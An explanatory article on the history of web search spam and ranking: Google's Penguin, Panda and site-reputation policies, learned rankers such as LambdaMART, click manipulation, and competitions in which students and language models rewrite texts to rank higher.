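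In September 2016, Google began running Penguin continuously and had it mostly discount bad links instead of lowering the whole site's ranking. This was much safer for honest site owners. Spammers also risked less, because they lost what they had paid for the links but kept whatever ranking the site had earned otherwise. The market for links survived and moved towards links that looked editorial, such as those in guest articles on real blogs. Some spammers also bought expired domains that respectable sites still linked to.

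### Content farms and Panda

By the late 2000s, spammers could do well by running content farms, without stuffing keywords or buying links for each page. A content farm published huge numbers of short articles, each written to match something people searched for, and earned money from the advertisements beside them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, Kim recalls farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. If an article earned half a cent per visit, it would cover its cost after 100 visits.

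The content farms exploited two ranking features, query matching and link counts. Their articles matched queries closely because the writers started from the queries. Google also judged a document's quality partly by how many others linked to it, which Nayak says helped large sites full of useless content. Both features had tracked quality when writing a page on an obscure question took effort and few people did it without knowing the subject. Once an article cost 50 cents, a page's existence was no longer evidence that its writer knew the subject.

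Kim started Google's page-quality team around 2008, when content farms were becoming a problem. The problem was still severe at the start of 2011, when Dash (2011) gathered complaints from several writers about spam in Google's results. One wrote that anything on the first page was typically some form of SEO spam.

Panda followed in February 2011. Google's engineers showed websites to outside raters and asked questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card or give their children medicine it recommended. The engineers then trained a classifier to tell trusted sites from untrusted ones using measurable properties of the pages. They chose the questions themselves but used training to find which properties predicted the answers. Google said the first version noticeably affected 11.8 percent of searches in the United States, an unusually large share for one change.

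Panda could lower the rankings of an entire site because part of it was poor. This made sense against content farms, where any single article might look acceptable and the pattern was visible only across thousands of them. But it also hurt sites with authors of mixed quality, including the careful authors. HubPages, which hosted articles by independent writers, lost much of its traffic. Later in 2011 it gave each author a subdomain so that Google could judge them separately, and it reported that some authors' traffic recovered.

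Panda did lasting damage to the original business of producing articles in bulk as cheaply as possible. But publishers still had an incentive to write for the ranker, and they learned to add outward signs of quality, such as named authors, long introductions and stock photographs. Kim says that page quality is still the most common complaint and that AI makes the problem worse.

### Mass-produced pages

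Language models cut the cost of an article from cents to a small fraction of a cent, and their text reads better than most of what the farms published. Google's main response before ChatGPT's release was the helpful-content system, launched in August 2022. Like Panda, it used a classifier and applied to whole sites. Google meant it to recognize sites with a lot of content written mainly to attract search engine visitors, and to rank all their pages lower.

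The September 2023 version of Google's helpful content system drew the strongest complaints. Many small independent publishers, including some who wrote from experience about travel, games or household products, said they had lost most of their visitors from Google. They found it hard to tell what to fix, because a classifier's rating of a whole site doesn't show which page or sentence lowered it. In March 2024 Google stopped running the system separately and made it part of its main ranking systems.

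In the same month, Google introduced three new spam policies. The first covers "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. An older rule focused on automatically generated text, but it became less useful once software could help with honest writing and low-paid writers could produce spam. The second covers expired domains bought for their old reputation, and the third covers third-party content on established sites. Google later said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45 percent, but it didn't publish the data or method behind that figure.

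Google has kept releasing spam updates since then. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports one in December 2024 that took a week to roll out and another in August 2025 that was expected to take about three weeks. According to Rijo, the third spam update of 2026, in August, covered every language and added no new categories of forbidden behaviour. Updates this frequent are closer to maintenance than to permanent repairs.

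### A year of measurements

Bevendorff and colleagues measured how long the effects of such updates last. They studied product reviews, where the writer has a conflict of interest. Many review sites earn a commission when a reader buys a product through their affiliate links, so a site can earn more by ranking well than by testing the products.

The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses BM25 to search a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also sorted the most common sites in the results into types by hand.

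| Source of results | Results with affiliate links | Spam, among the most common sites | Review farms, among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir (BM25) | 18% | 3% | 10% |

In the collection that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35 percent of pages had affiliate links. According to the paper's abstract, most search results use affiliate marketing, but the shares in the table don't support that. The average number of affiliate links fell steadily from the first result to the twentieth. Higher-ranked pages were longer, easier to read and more repetitive on average. The researchers stress that these averages, taken over huge numbers of pages, can't predict where a particular page will rank.

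Several spam sites disappeared after Google's helpful-content update of August 2022 and its product-review update the following month. The number of affiliate links in Google's results fell sharply on the pages with the most of them, and fell again after updates in February and April 2023, but it rose gradually between updates. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. In the same period, the vocabulary of pages became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which suggests that removing the worst spam didn't raise the general standard of writing.

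Spammers could adapt quickly because individual sites were disposable. Some sites started as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Others seemed to be old domains that a new owner had bought or hijacked. Most of the review spam sites were defunct by the last round of collection. A spammer who expects to lose a site within months only needs it to earn back its cost before then.

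The study can't settle the question in its title, because it began in 2022 and has no earlier results to compare with. Searches for product reviews also probably return worse results than most searches. Affiliate links are only a rough sign of poor quality, since some of the most careful reviewers use them too. The program that identified review pages was right 79 percent of the time.

ChatNoir's BM25 ranker returned less spam, but this doesn't mean that it resists spam better than Google's ranker does. Nobody earns money by ranking well on a small research engine, so nobody optimizes for it. ChatNoir also searched a different set of pages and found fewer reviews of any kind (39 percent of its results, against 54 percent for Startpage). If Google went back to plain BM25, SEO practitioners would start targeting it immediately.

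Magazines were the most common type of site to enter the top results for the first time. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that adding a separate, low-quality review section to a respected publication is profitable.

### Renting a site's reputation

A site's reputation is useful evidence about a new page because a newspaper or university that has published carefully for years will probably continue to do so. Faking a reputation from scratch is very expensive, but renting one costs far less. A company that sells coupons or casino reviews can pay a newspaper for a section of its website, or share the revenue, and the new pages benefit from links and trust that the journalists earned. The industry calls this "parasite SEO".

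Google announced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it in the United States in May. Many publishers responded by becoming more involved in the content, for example through licensing deals or part-ownership. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) ruled out this workaround in November by making third-party content a violation whenever its purpose is to exploit the host's ranking, even if the host supervises it. Freelance articles and affiliate links do not violate the policy by themselves. Google also warned that moving an offending section elsewhere on the same domain might count as an attempt to get around the policy.

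Enforcement relied on manual actions, in which a human reviewer penalizes a specific part of a site. A reviewer can weigh evidence about purpose that a ranker would miss, but two reviewers may judge similar cases differently. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports that Google was enforcing the policy in Germany by January 2025. In April, European media associations complained to the European Commission of "non-transparent manual penalty adjustments and inconsistent policy enforcement", according to MLex's *Google's 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news publishers, and a penalty could remove either from search results almost overnight.

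The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's spam policy on 13 November 2025, as Reuters' *Google hit with EU antitrust investigation into its spam policy* (2025) reports. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies may treat businesses that depend on them. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the act. Google called the investigation misguided, but in May 2026 it offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites.

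Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (28 August 2026) announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searches made from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section concerned from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can rank well in Berlin and badly in Boston. Publishers who disagree with a penalty can now also seek mediation if their appeal to Google fails.

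The Commission's spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google, however, says it remains committed to the policy and has only adjusted its enforcement. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) still describes the policy as an active spam policy in October 2026, with the penalties lifted in the EEA.

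Separation and demotion can affect a good page very differently. Suppose a ranker adds points for a page's content to points for its site's reputation. A newspaper's rented coupon section gets 2 points for content and 4 for the newspaper's reputation, so its total of 6 beats an independent coupon site with 4 for content and 1 for reputation. Separation removes the section's 4 reputation points and puts the independent site ahead. If a partner of the newspaper writes an excellent guide that gets 7 points for content, the guide still ranks first after separation. Demotion would instead subtract a penalty from the guide's full total of 11. A penalty of 5 points would leave it with 6, barely ahead of the independent site, and a penalty of 7 would put it behind.

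Separation therefore corrects the feature that the section exploited, much as Penguin did when it began to discount bad links. Google doesn't have to prove what a publisher intended, and an honest section separated by mistake loses only the reputation it borrowed. But Google's systems must first detect that a section is independent of the main site, which is harder if a publisher spreads a partner's articles among its own. Google also hasn't said when separation will take effect, and until it does, a rented section in the EEA can keep the newspaper's ranking advantage.

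## What did learned rankers gain, and why did Google keep hand-built features?

Google made most of its repairs by changing one feature or adding one penalty at a time. Microsoft and Yahoo used training algorithms to combine their features, and the resulting rankers ordered pages better in tests than simpler formulas did. By 2008 Google had a learned ranker that did about as well as its hand-tuned formula, but Google kept the formula. The two main reasons people at Google gave over the years were that a learned ranker might fail badly on unfamiliar queries and that engineers would find it hard to repair.

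### Training a ranker on graded pages

A learned ranker learns from examples that people have graded. Chapelle and Chang describe how Yahoo collected them. Engineers drew queries at random from the search logs, ran each through several rankers, including competitors' search engines, and pooled the top five results from each. Professional editors then graded each page for its query as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad. In the American data, half the pages were fair and fewer than 2 percent were perfect. Editors reserved the perfect grade for the site a searcher was trying to reach. Each query had 24 pages on average.

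RankNet, Microsoft's neural ranker, learned from pairs of graded pages. For each pair, the pairwise loss pushed the better page's score up and the other page's score down. A query with 24 pages can have up to 276 pairs, but Burges explains that training can add up the pushes on each page and then update the network once per query. With this change, training time went from growing nearly quadratically with the number of pages per query to growing nearly linearly.

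RankNet's weakness was that it was trained to reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs wherever they occurred in the list. Burges gives an example that amounts to a list with two relevant pages, in first and fifteenth place. The 13 irrelevant pages above the lower one make 13 wrongly ordered pairs. Moving the top page down three places and the lower one up five reduces that to 11, so the new list is better by RankNet's measure but worse for anyone who reads only the first few results.

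Microsoft judged its results by a measure that favours the top of the list, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). If the page in position $i$ has grade $y_i$, from 0 for bad to 4 for perfect, then

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

and NDCG divides this by the highest value possible for that query. If the relevant pages in Burges's example have grade 1 and the others grade 0, the move that pleased RankNet lowers DCG from 1.25 to 0.72.

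Training can't optimize NDCG directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order and NDCG unchanged, and NDCG jumps when two pages change places. LambdaRank, Microsoft's next ranker, kept RankNet's push for each pair and multiplied it by the change in NDCG that swapping the two pages would cause. If an excellent page sits just below a fair one, swapping them raises DCG by 2.21 in first and second place, but by only 0.07 in ninth and tenth. For the same gap in scores, LambdaRank therefore pushes the pair at the top about 30 times as hard.

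LambdaMART uses these pushes to build decision trees instead of adjusting a neural network. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the push on every page from the current scores.
2. Grow a small tree that predicts a page's push from its features. At each fork, the algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the split that best separates pages with different pushes.
3. Add the tree's predictions to the scores and start again.

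One boosted-tree ranker that Yahoo trained had 2,400 trees with 20 nodes each, or 48,000 nodes in all. An engineer can read any single fork in these trees, but would struggle to tell which forks to change if a bad page ranked first.

### Faster experiments at Microsoft

In 2004, Microsoft used a system called The Flying Dutchman, which needed several days and a cluster of computers to produce a ranking model. RankNet took about an hour on one machine, according to Burges in *Machine Learning for Industry*. In Microsoft's later retrospective, Burges gives the time as a couple of hours. Either way, engineers could try an idea and see the result the same day.

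By 2004 Microsoft was already training its rankers rather than tuning them by hand, but its system, The Flying Dutchman, could produce only linear rankers, in which each feature has a single weight. Its successor, RankNet, could also learn curved relationships and combinations of features. Burges reports that RankNet made the results significantly more relevant, but gives no figures.

Burges thinks training speed mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as long as the algorithm was flexible enough. Boosted trees eventually trained about a hundred times faster than the neural networks and could handle larger datasets. Microsoft logged more than 670,000 boosted-tree training runs in one year, for all purposes, although many were of the same model with different settings.

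People still had to supply the features. For each candidate page, Bing computed several thousand, including whether the page referred to a person or place named in the query.

### What learning added in the Yahoo challenge

Yahoo's 2010 contest gives the clearest public measure of how much combining features better improved search rankings. The company released data from its search engine in two countries, covering 36,251 queries, 883,000 pages and 700 features. More than a thousand teams registered, and 363 of them submitted rankings for the main track, which used only the American data.

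Yahoo judged the entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which models a searcher who reads down the list until a page satisfies them. A perfect page satisfies the searcher with probability 15/16, an excellent one with 7/16, a good one with 3/16 and a fair one with 1/16. A list scores $1/i$ if the searcher stops at position $i$, and ERR is the expected score. A list that starts with a perfect page therefore has an ERR of at least 0.94, while a good page followed only by bad ones gives 0.19.

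| Ranker | ERR on test queries | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching alone | 0.4285 | – |
| Linear ranker | 0.4368 | 0.0083 |
| Boosted trees | 0.4620 | 0.0252 |
| Winning entry | 0.4686 | 0.0066 |

The first row is an extended version of BM25, one of the most useful single features in the data. The linear ranker learned a weight for each feature, and Yahoo's own boosted trees learned how to combine them. Moving from linear weights to trees accounted for 63 percent of the total gain. The two steps were closer in size by NDCG, where the linear ranker added 0.027 and the trees added another 0.031.

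Trees have an advantage over weighted sums with features that describe only the query, such as its length or how often people search for it. In a weighted sum, such a feature adds the same amount to every page for that query, so it can't affect their order. A tree can use the feature to change how other features affect the score, for example by giving clicks more influence when the query is common.

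The winning team, led by Burges, added together 12 rankers, eight of them LambdaMART models. Its lead over the second team was small enough to be due to chance. Yahoo trained its boosted trees by ordinary regression on the editors' grades, without using pairs or NDCG, and they still came close to the winner. Chapelle and Chang concluded that the choice of loss matters much less once a ranker is flexible enough to fit the data.

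The contest didn't test a formula like Google's. Every competitor received features that Yahoo's engineers had already designed and selected for their ability to predict relevance. The linear baseline also lacked the hand-drawn curves that Google's engineers applied to features before adding them up. Yahoo had instead replaced each value with its rank among all the values of that feature. A weighted sum with well-chosen curves could have done better than 0.4368, though nobody knows by how much.

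### Google's learned ranker of 2008

Anand Rajaraman's blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reports what Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told him: Google's best learned model was "as good as, and sometimes better than" the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality measures. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), which relies on Rajaraman's account, reports that Google ran the model alongside the formula and got very similar results. Rajaraman's account gives no figures.

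Norvig suggested two reasons why Google still used the formula. One was hubris, since the people who had built it believed they could beat a machine. The other was the search team's fear that a learned model would be more likely than the formula to make catastrophic errors on searches unlike any in its training data.

Good average scores wouldn't rule out such errors. Nayak, the Google engineer, later used a set of 15,000 queries to illustrate how the company tests changes, in testimony reported in Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*. A type of query that makes up one search in 100,000 would be missing from about 86 percent of random samples of that size. Rankers with similar averages can also differ widely on individual queries. The best entries in the Yahoo contest all scored close to 0.47, but choosing the best of the top ten rankings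 for each query would have raised the score to 0.497.

Hand-tuned formulas also fail on unusual queries, as Google's did with the Teak Patio in Palo Alto. But an engineer who has drawn the curve that turns a feature into a score knows whether the feature raises or lowers a page's score and the most it can add, even for a query nobody has tried. In a learned tree, a threshold may be based on only a handful of pages, and the threshold's effect depends on the other splits a page passes through.

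Rare queries are another reason to use learned models. In one example from an internal Google presentation, pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". The set of 15,000 graded queries contained only a couple of relevant examples, while Google's click records contained about a million. Few engineers would think of writing a feature for this pattern, but a model trained on clicks could learn it.

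### RankBrain and DeepRank

Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search team until 2016, was wary of machine learning because its behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to understand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*. He still approved RankBrain, a neural model that Google introduced in 2015 after about a year of work. RankBrain may adjust the scores of the 20 or 30 pages that the older features ranked highest.

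In a widely reported test, RankBrain predicted Google's top search result more accurately than Google engineers did. Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015) reports that the engineers were right 70 percent of the time and RankBrain 80 percent. The Christian Science Monitor took this to mean that RankBrain ranked pages better than people, but the test didn't show that, because Google's ranking may itself have been wrong.

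Google experimented with turning RankBrain off. Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, said that doing so would hurt users as much as failing to serve half the pages on Wikipedia. Nayak later testified that removing all of Wikipedia would lower Google's main quality score by about half a point, which he called "a pretty significant difference".

DeepRank came after RankBrain and has taken over some of its work. It uses BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. According to an internal document that lawyers read out at the antitrust trial, DeepRank improved relevance significantly. Asked what it had learned, Nayak said he was confident that it had learned something about language and the world, but that he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of what.

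Google limited how much these models affected its rankings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) quotes Nayak's testimony that there is "no sense in which we have turned over our ranking to these systems". Google balances the models' scores against each other and against older features, such as Navboost's record of clicks. Nayak also thought it would be risky to let deep learning do all the ranking, because the results would be very hard to control.

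Google also keeps the older features because learned models take more computation. RankBrain takes too much to run on hundreds of pages for each query. MUM, a larger language model, reached "essentially human-level performance" on some of Google's scoring measures, according to the court, while an earlier model had been fairly weak on them. But MUM is too slow to run on every query. Google's guide to its ranking systems says the company doesn't use MUM for general ranking, and Google instead uses it to train smaller models for specific tasks.

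The evidence on Norvig's fear is mixed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes from the January 2025 call with Nayak, the neural model RankEmbed works well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. Yet Google built this generation of models partly to help where it has little click data. Navboost can't help a page that nobody has clicked on, but a model that has learned that two phrases mean the same thing can apply what it learned about one to the other.

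Google was more willing to let training set the weights for narrow tasks, such as choosing which of several copies of a page to list. In a talk quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google's John Mueller said that the traditional method gives each clue a weight, for example one for redirects and another for links within the site. Google now uses machine learning to choose which copy to list.

### Features that engineers can repair

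According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a February 2025 call, Hyung-Jin Kim said Google kept its hand-built features because it "knows what to fix" if anything breaks. Kim said Microsoft uses machine learning to build very complex systems, and when something goes wrong, engineers may not know where to look or how to change the function. Deep learning has made this problem worse, according to Kim, who considers the difference a big advantage for Google over Bing.

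The two companies' methods overlapped, since Google fits most of its curves to data and Bing's trees used hand-made features. The main difference is how much each company fitted at once. A Google engineer who refits the curve for one feature can plot it before and after to see what changed. When Bing retrained its trees, the thresholds for thousands of features could change together.

Kim says being able to edit a feature helped Google respond when the press drew attention to bad results. In Nayak's example, Google once reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", and engineers changed the ranking to put reliable pages first. The public notes don't list the features they changed. Engineers who had to retrain a whole ranker could add graded examples of such queries, but would then have to check what else the new model had learned.

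Bing's engineers saw an advantage in the method Kim criticizes. Frédéric Dubut of Bing said the aim was to rank pages in the order human raters would, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing*. He thought doing this across the whole web required the ranker to generalize as much as possible, which modern machine learning does very well. Neither company has published figures on how quickly it repairs bad results, so Kim's comparison remains a competitor's opinion.

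Google also tried to make the neural models easier to inspect. Its engineers found they could break DeepRank's output into components that resembled the traditional features. For example, if DeepRank raised a page's score by 3 points, 2 might come from a component for how well the page fits the topic and 1 from a component for its quality. An engineer could then compare each component with the matching hand-built feature. The notes don't describe Google's actual components or how it extracts them. According to Nayak, combining the components with the traditional features gave better results. Kim describes a system called eDeepRank that also aims to make a language model's scores more transparent, but admits knowing little about its details.

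Google's position may be changing. In the same call, Nayak said the company was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models playing a larger part in retrieving, ranking and presenting results. The time they took to run was still a constraint.

### How far to trust these accounts

Both calls took place while Google was fighting an order to share data with competitors, and Google's lawyers and economic consultants took part. Its economists told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that competitors would copy Google's work instead of innovating, so Google had an interest in showing that its features had taken great effort to build and would be easy to copy. Kim makes both points repeatedly, about page quality, unusual cases and the box that offers help to people who search for suicide.

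This is a good reason to doubt Kim's claims about how much effort the features took and how much better they made Google than Bing. The argument about repairs is more credible, because Google employees were making it well before the government sued in 2020. Gary Illyes of Google said in 2017 that machine learning wouldn't take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017). Nayak also testified that deep-learning systems are "much harder to understand". The court cited this as one reason Google still needed user data, a finding that hurt Google's case.

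An anonymous former Google engineer who worked on search from 2019 to 2023 gives a less flattering account from outside the litigation. The engineer says Singhal had argued in an internal document for using less machine learning, or at least containing it, so that people could still debug the ranking. After Singhal left, teams launched as many deep-learning projects as they could. According to the engineer, the newer systems' faults were less obvious than the older systems', often didn't show up in Google's measurements, and grew worse as engineers added more layers.

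The same engineer also found an old off-by-one error in a formula. It had been reordering the top results for 15 percent of queries since 2015, at least four years. If the account is accurate, Google's testing missed the error all that time, even though its engineers could have read the formula whenever they wanted. Someone opens the debugging tool when a result is visibly bad, as with the missing Teak Patio, but may not when two reasonable results are in the wrong order.

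### X's feed ranker

The social network X went further than Google in replacing hand-built features. In January 2026 it published the code for its "For You" feed, which chooses posts to show each user. X (2026) wrote in the accompanying description that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A neural network based on xAI's language model Grok now predicts from a user's past likes, replies and shares how they will respond to each new post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* repeats the claim.

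The published design keeps more hand-built parts than the announcement suggests. The network predicts the probabilities of 15 actions, including liking a post, replying to it, blocking its author and reporting it. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

X gives positive weights to actions such as likes and negative weights to blocks and reports. It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Other rules remove posts that are too old or contain words the user has muted. An update in May 2026 added code for separate classifiers that detect spam and violations of X's rules.

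The code that X published in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, already used a similar weighted sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes it and notes that platforms often adjust these weights. X removed the hand-made features that went into the predictions but kept a readable formula for combining them.

To illustrate what people can still repair, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100.

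| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score | Score if a report counts −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Angry argument | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Doubling the penalty for reports puts the photo first, and engineers can calculate this without understanding the network. But if the network wrongly predicts that nobody will report the argument, changing the penalty won't help. The engineers would have to retrain the network or add a rule outside it. The same limit applies to a rubric if the model that judges the criteria makes a mistake.

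X hasn't published a comparison of the new ranker with the old one. Elon Musk, its owner, called the new algorithm "dumb" and said it needed "massive improvements", according to LexisNexis, while users complained of lost reach and low-quality posts. Such complaints would probably follow any large change to a feed.

Hand-made features are also easier to give up in a feed than in web search. X's network predicts whether a user will like or reply to a post, and X can observe the result almost immediately. Google can't treat clicks as its goal in the same way. Nayak says Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and because a click is a poor sign that a page was useful.

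## Were learned rankers harder to manipulate?

Experiments don't show that learned rankers were harder to manipulate in general. When students edited texts to rank higher, the rankings produced by simple text-matching formulas changed less than those produced by trained models. In a 2025 comparison, automated writers could raise texts under every kind of ranker. Adding query words worked less well on rankers built from language models. But learned rankers can also train on users' clicks, which gave site owners something new to tamper with.

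### Clicks as training data

Human raters can grade only a small sample of queries, while every search gives a company free click data. But clicks depend partly on a page's position. Researchers call this position bias, and it is how one of Google's early click features went wrong. In a 2005 experiment, Joachims and colleagues swapped Google's top two results without telling the participants, who still clicked more often on whichever page was on top.

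One way to correct for this is to split the click rate into the chance that a user looks at a position and the chance that a user who looks also clicks. Suppose 90 percent of users look at the first result and 45 percent at the second. Of the users who look, 30 percent click on page A and 40 percent click on page B. If A is first and B second, 27 percent of all users click on A and 18 percent click on B, so raw clicks favour A. Dividing each rate by the share of users who looked at that position recovers the 30 and 40 percent, which favour B. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the call with the Google engineer Pandu Nayak give the query "currency conversion" as an example where the first result may be perfectly reasonable without being better than the second.

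This correction gives extra weight to fake clicks as well as honest ones. If only 5 percent of users look at the tenth result, it multiplies the weight of each click there by 20, including clicks that the page's owner paid for. Owners can hire people, or write software, to search for a phrase and click on their page. In 2014 the SEO specialist Rand Fishkin asked Twitter followers to do this for a blog post, which rose from seventh place to first within hours. That was one uncontrolled test, and the attention may have helped the post in other ways.

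Navboost, Google's record of clicks, uses the last 13 months of data and separates users by location and device type. This lets the ranker pick up local differences but leaves some counts very small. Thirty fake clicks would hardly matter for a query with 200,000 real ones, but would outnumber the real clicks on a page that 20 people in one town had chosen.

Nayak objected to simply predicting clicks because they can be manipulated and because they are a poor sign of usefulness. Someone may click on a misleading title, for example, and learn nothing. Both problems are easier to contain when clicks are one feature among many, because engineers can cap the feature or remove it. If a ranker has trained on fake clicks, engineers have to clean the data and retrain the ranker, because the fake clicks have already changed its parameters.

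### Competitions between writers

On the real web, researchers can't see why an owner changed a page. Raifer and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by running a ranking competition among 52 students. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Five or six students competed for each of 31 queries, with plain texts of up to 150 words. The competition had eight rounds. After each round, students saw the ranking and everyone's texts, but not the ranker, and could revise their own text for the next round. Students earned bonus points for the course by ranking high.

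The hidden ranker was LambdaMART, which used only features of the text. The organizers also penalized copying, as well as texts that at least four of five human annotators had marked as spam or keyword stuffing. Of the 1,279 texts, 1,113 were relevant to their query, but the share fell as the competition went on.

Students tended to imitate the previous winner. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, summarize Raifer and colleagues' game-theoretic explanation. Suppose a writer believes that the score rises with the number of query words up to some ideal number and then falls, but doesn't know the ideal. The writer's text has two query words and the winner's has six. Using four or eight would win if that number is the ideal, but four would lose if the ideal is six or more, and eight would lose if it is six or fewer. Using six ties with the winner whatever the ideal is. Copying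 the winner therefore limits how much the writer can regret the choice after learning the ideal, a criterion called minimax regret.

Goren and colleagues ranked the students' texts again with two learned rankers, a new LambdaMART model and RankSVM, a weighted sum whose weights come from training. From one round to the next, the top result changed 60 percent of the time under LambdaMART and 40 percent under RankSVM. RankSVM's rankings were also slightly more accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance.

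For a weighted sum, they could also prove a limit on how much an edit changes the score. If $w$ is the list of weights and $v$ is the change in a page's features, then

$$|w \cdot v| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert$$

where the double bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow. Weights of 3 and 4 have length 5, so an edit of length 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.5. Training can keep the weights small by penalizing their length, a form of regularization. The limit alone doesn't prove that smaller weights make the order steadier, because halving every weight also halves the gaps between pages. But in the experiments, stronger regularization did go with steadier rankings. This was also true of LambdaMART, where it meant fewer trees with fewer leaves.

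*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to 11 rankers. The top result changed least often with BM25 and another classic text-matching formula, and most often with LambdaMART. Neural rankers did about as well as the learned rankers with hand-made features.

This comparison is biased against LambdaMART because the students had spent eight rounds writing for it and none for BM25. Steadiness also isn't the same as resistance to manipulation, since a ranker unaffected by edits would be perfectly steady but would never reward a real improvement.

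In Nachimovsky and Raiber's study, 84 students wrote texts on 30 topics for two different rankers under the same rules. Each text competed for three wordings of the same request at once. Some competitions used LambdaMART with nine features, and others used only the language model BERT, whose score was also one of LambdaMART's features. Among texts that won at least one wording, at least 65 percent won all three under LambdaMART, compared with fewer than 9 percent under BERT.

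Winning for all three wordings was therefore much harder under BERT. This may be partly because BERT was sensitive to differences in wording that didn't matter to the searcher, which would not count in its favour. The three wordings expressed the same need, and annotators judged more than 97 percent of the texts relevant.

Competing for several queries can also keep writers editing indefinitely. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's example, two writers each divide a page's emphasis among three queries, and the ranker rewards more emphasis on a query, up to half the page.

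| Step | Writer A's emphasis | Writer B's emphasis | Queries won by the writer who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | – |
| B moves | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 3 |
| A moves | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 |
| B moves | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 |

After the last move, the two writers have swapped roles, and so have the first and third queries, so the cycle can start again. The game has a stable pair of pages, but writers who keep making their best immediate reply may never reach it.

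### Language models as writers

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models. Four or five copies of a model competed for each query over 30 rounds, with recent rankings in their prompts. The models imitated winners even more than the students had. In games between copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the five texts were still distinct by the end.

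The researchers also varied the ranker, using BM25 in some games and embedding models in others. An embedding model turns the query and the text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The ranker had little effect on how quickly the texts converged, while the writing model had a large effect. But convergence doesn't measure how far a poor text could rise in the ranking, so some rankers may still have been easier to exploit than others.

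Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, had different programs revise texts from earlier student competitions and recorded the change in rank as a share of the largest change possible. For example, moving from fifth place to third in a list of five gives 0.5. The table shows the average for some of the pairings.

| Writer | BM25 ranker | Contriever ranker (embeddings) | Gemma ranker | Llama ranker |
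|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Word-matching program | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Contriever program | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Each ranker was most vulnerable to a writer of its own kind. The word-matching program, which replaced one sentence in a text with another that had more query words or was more like the top-ranked texts, did best against BM25 and barely changed texts' positions under the Llama ranker. Llama as a writer showed the opposite pattern, and its gain against the ranker built from the same model was about 50% larger than the word-matching program's gain against BM25. One likely reason is that rankers built from language models tend to favour text written by language models, as earlier studies had found.

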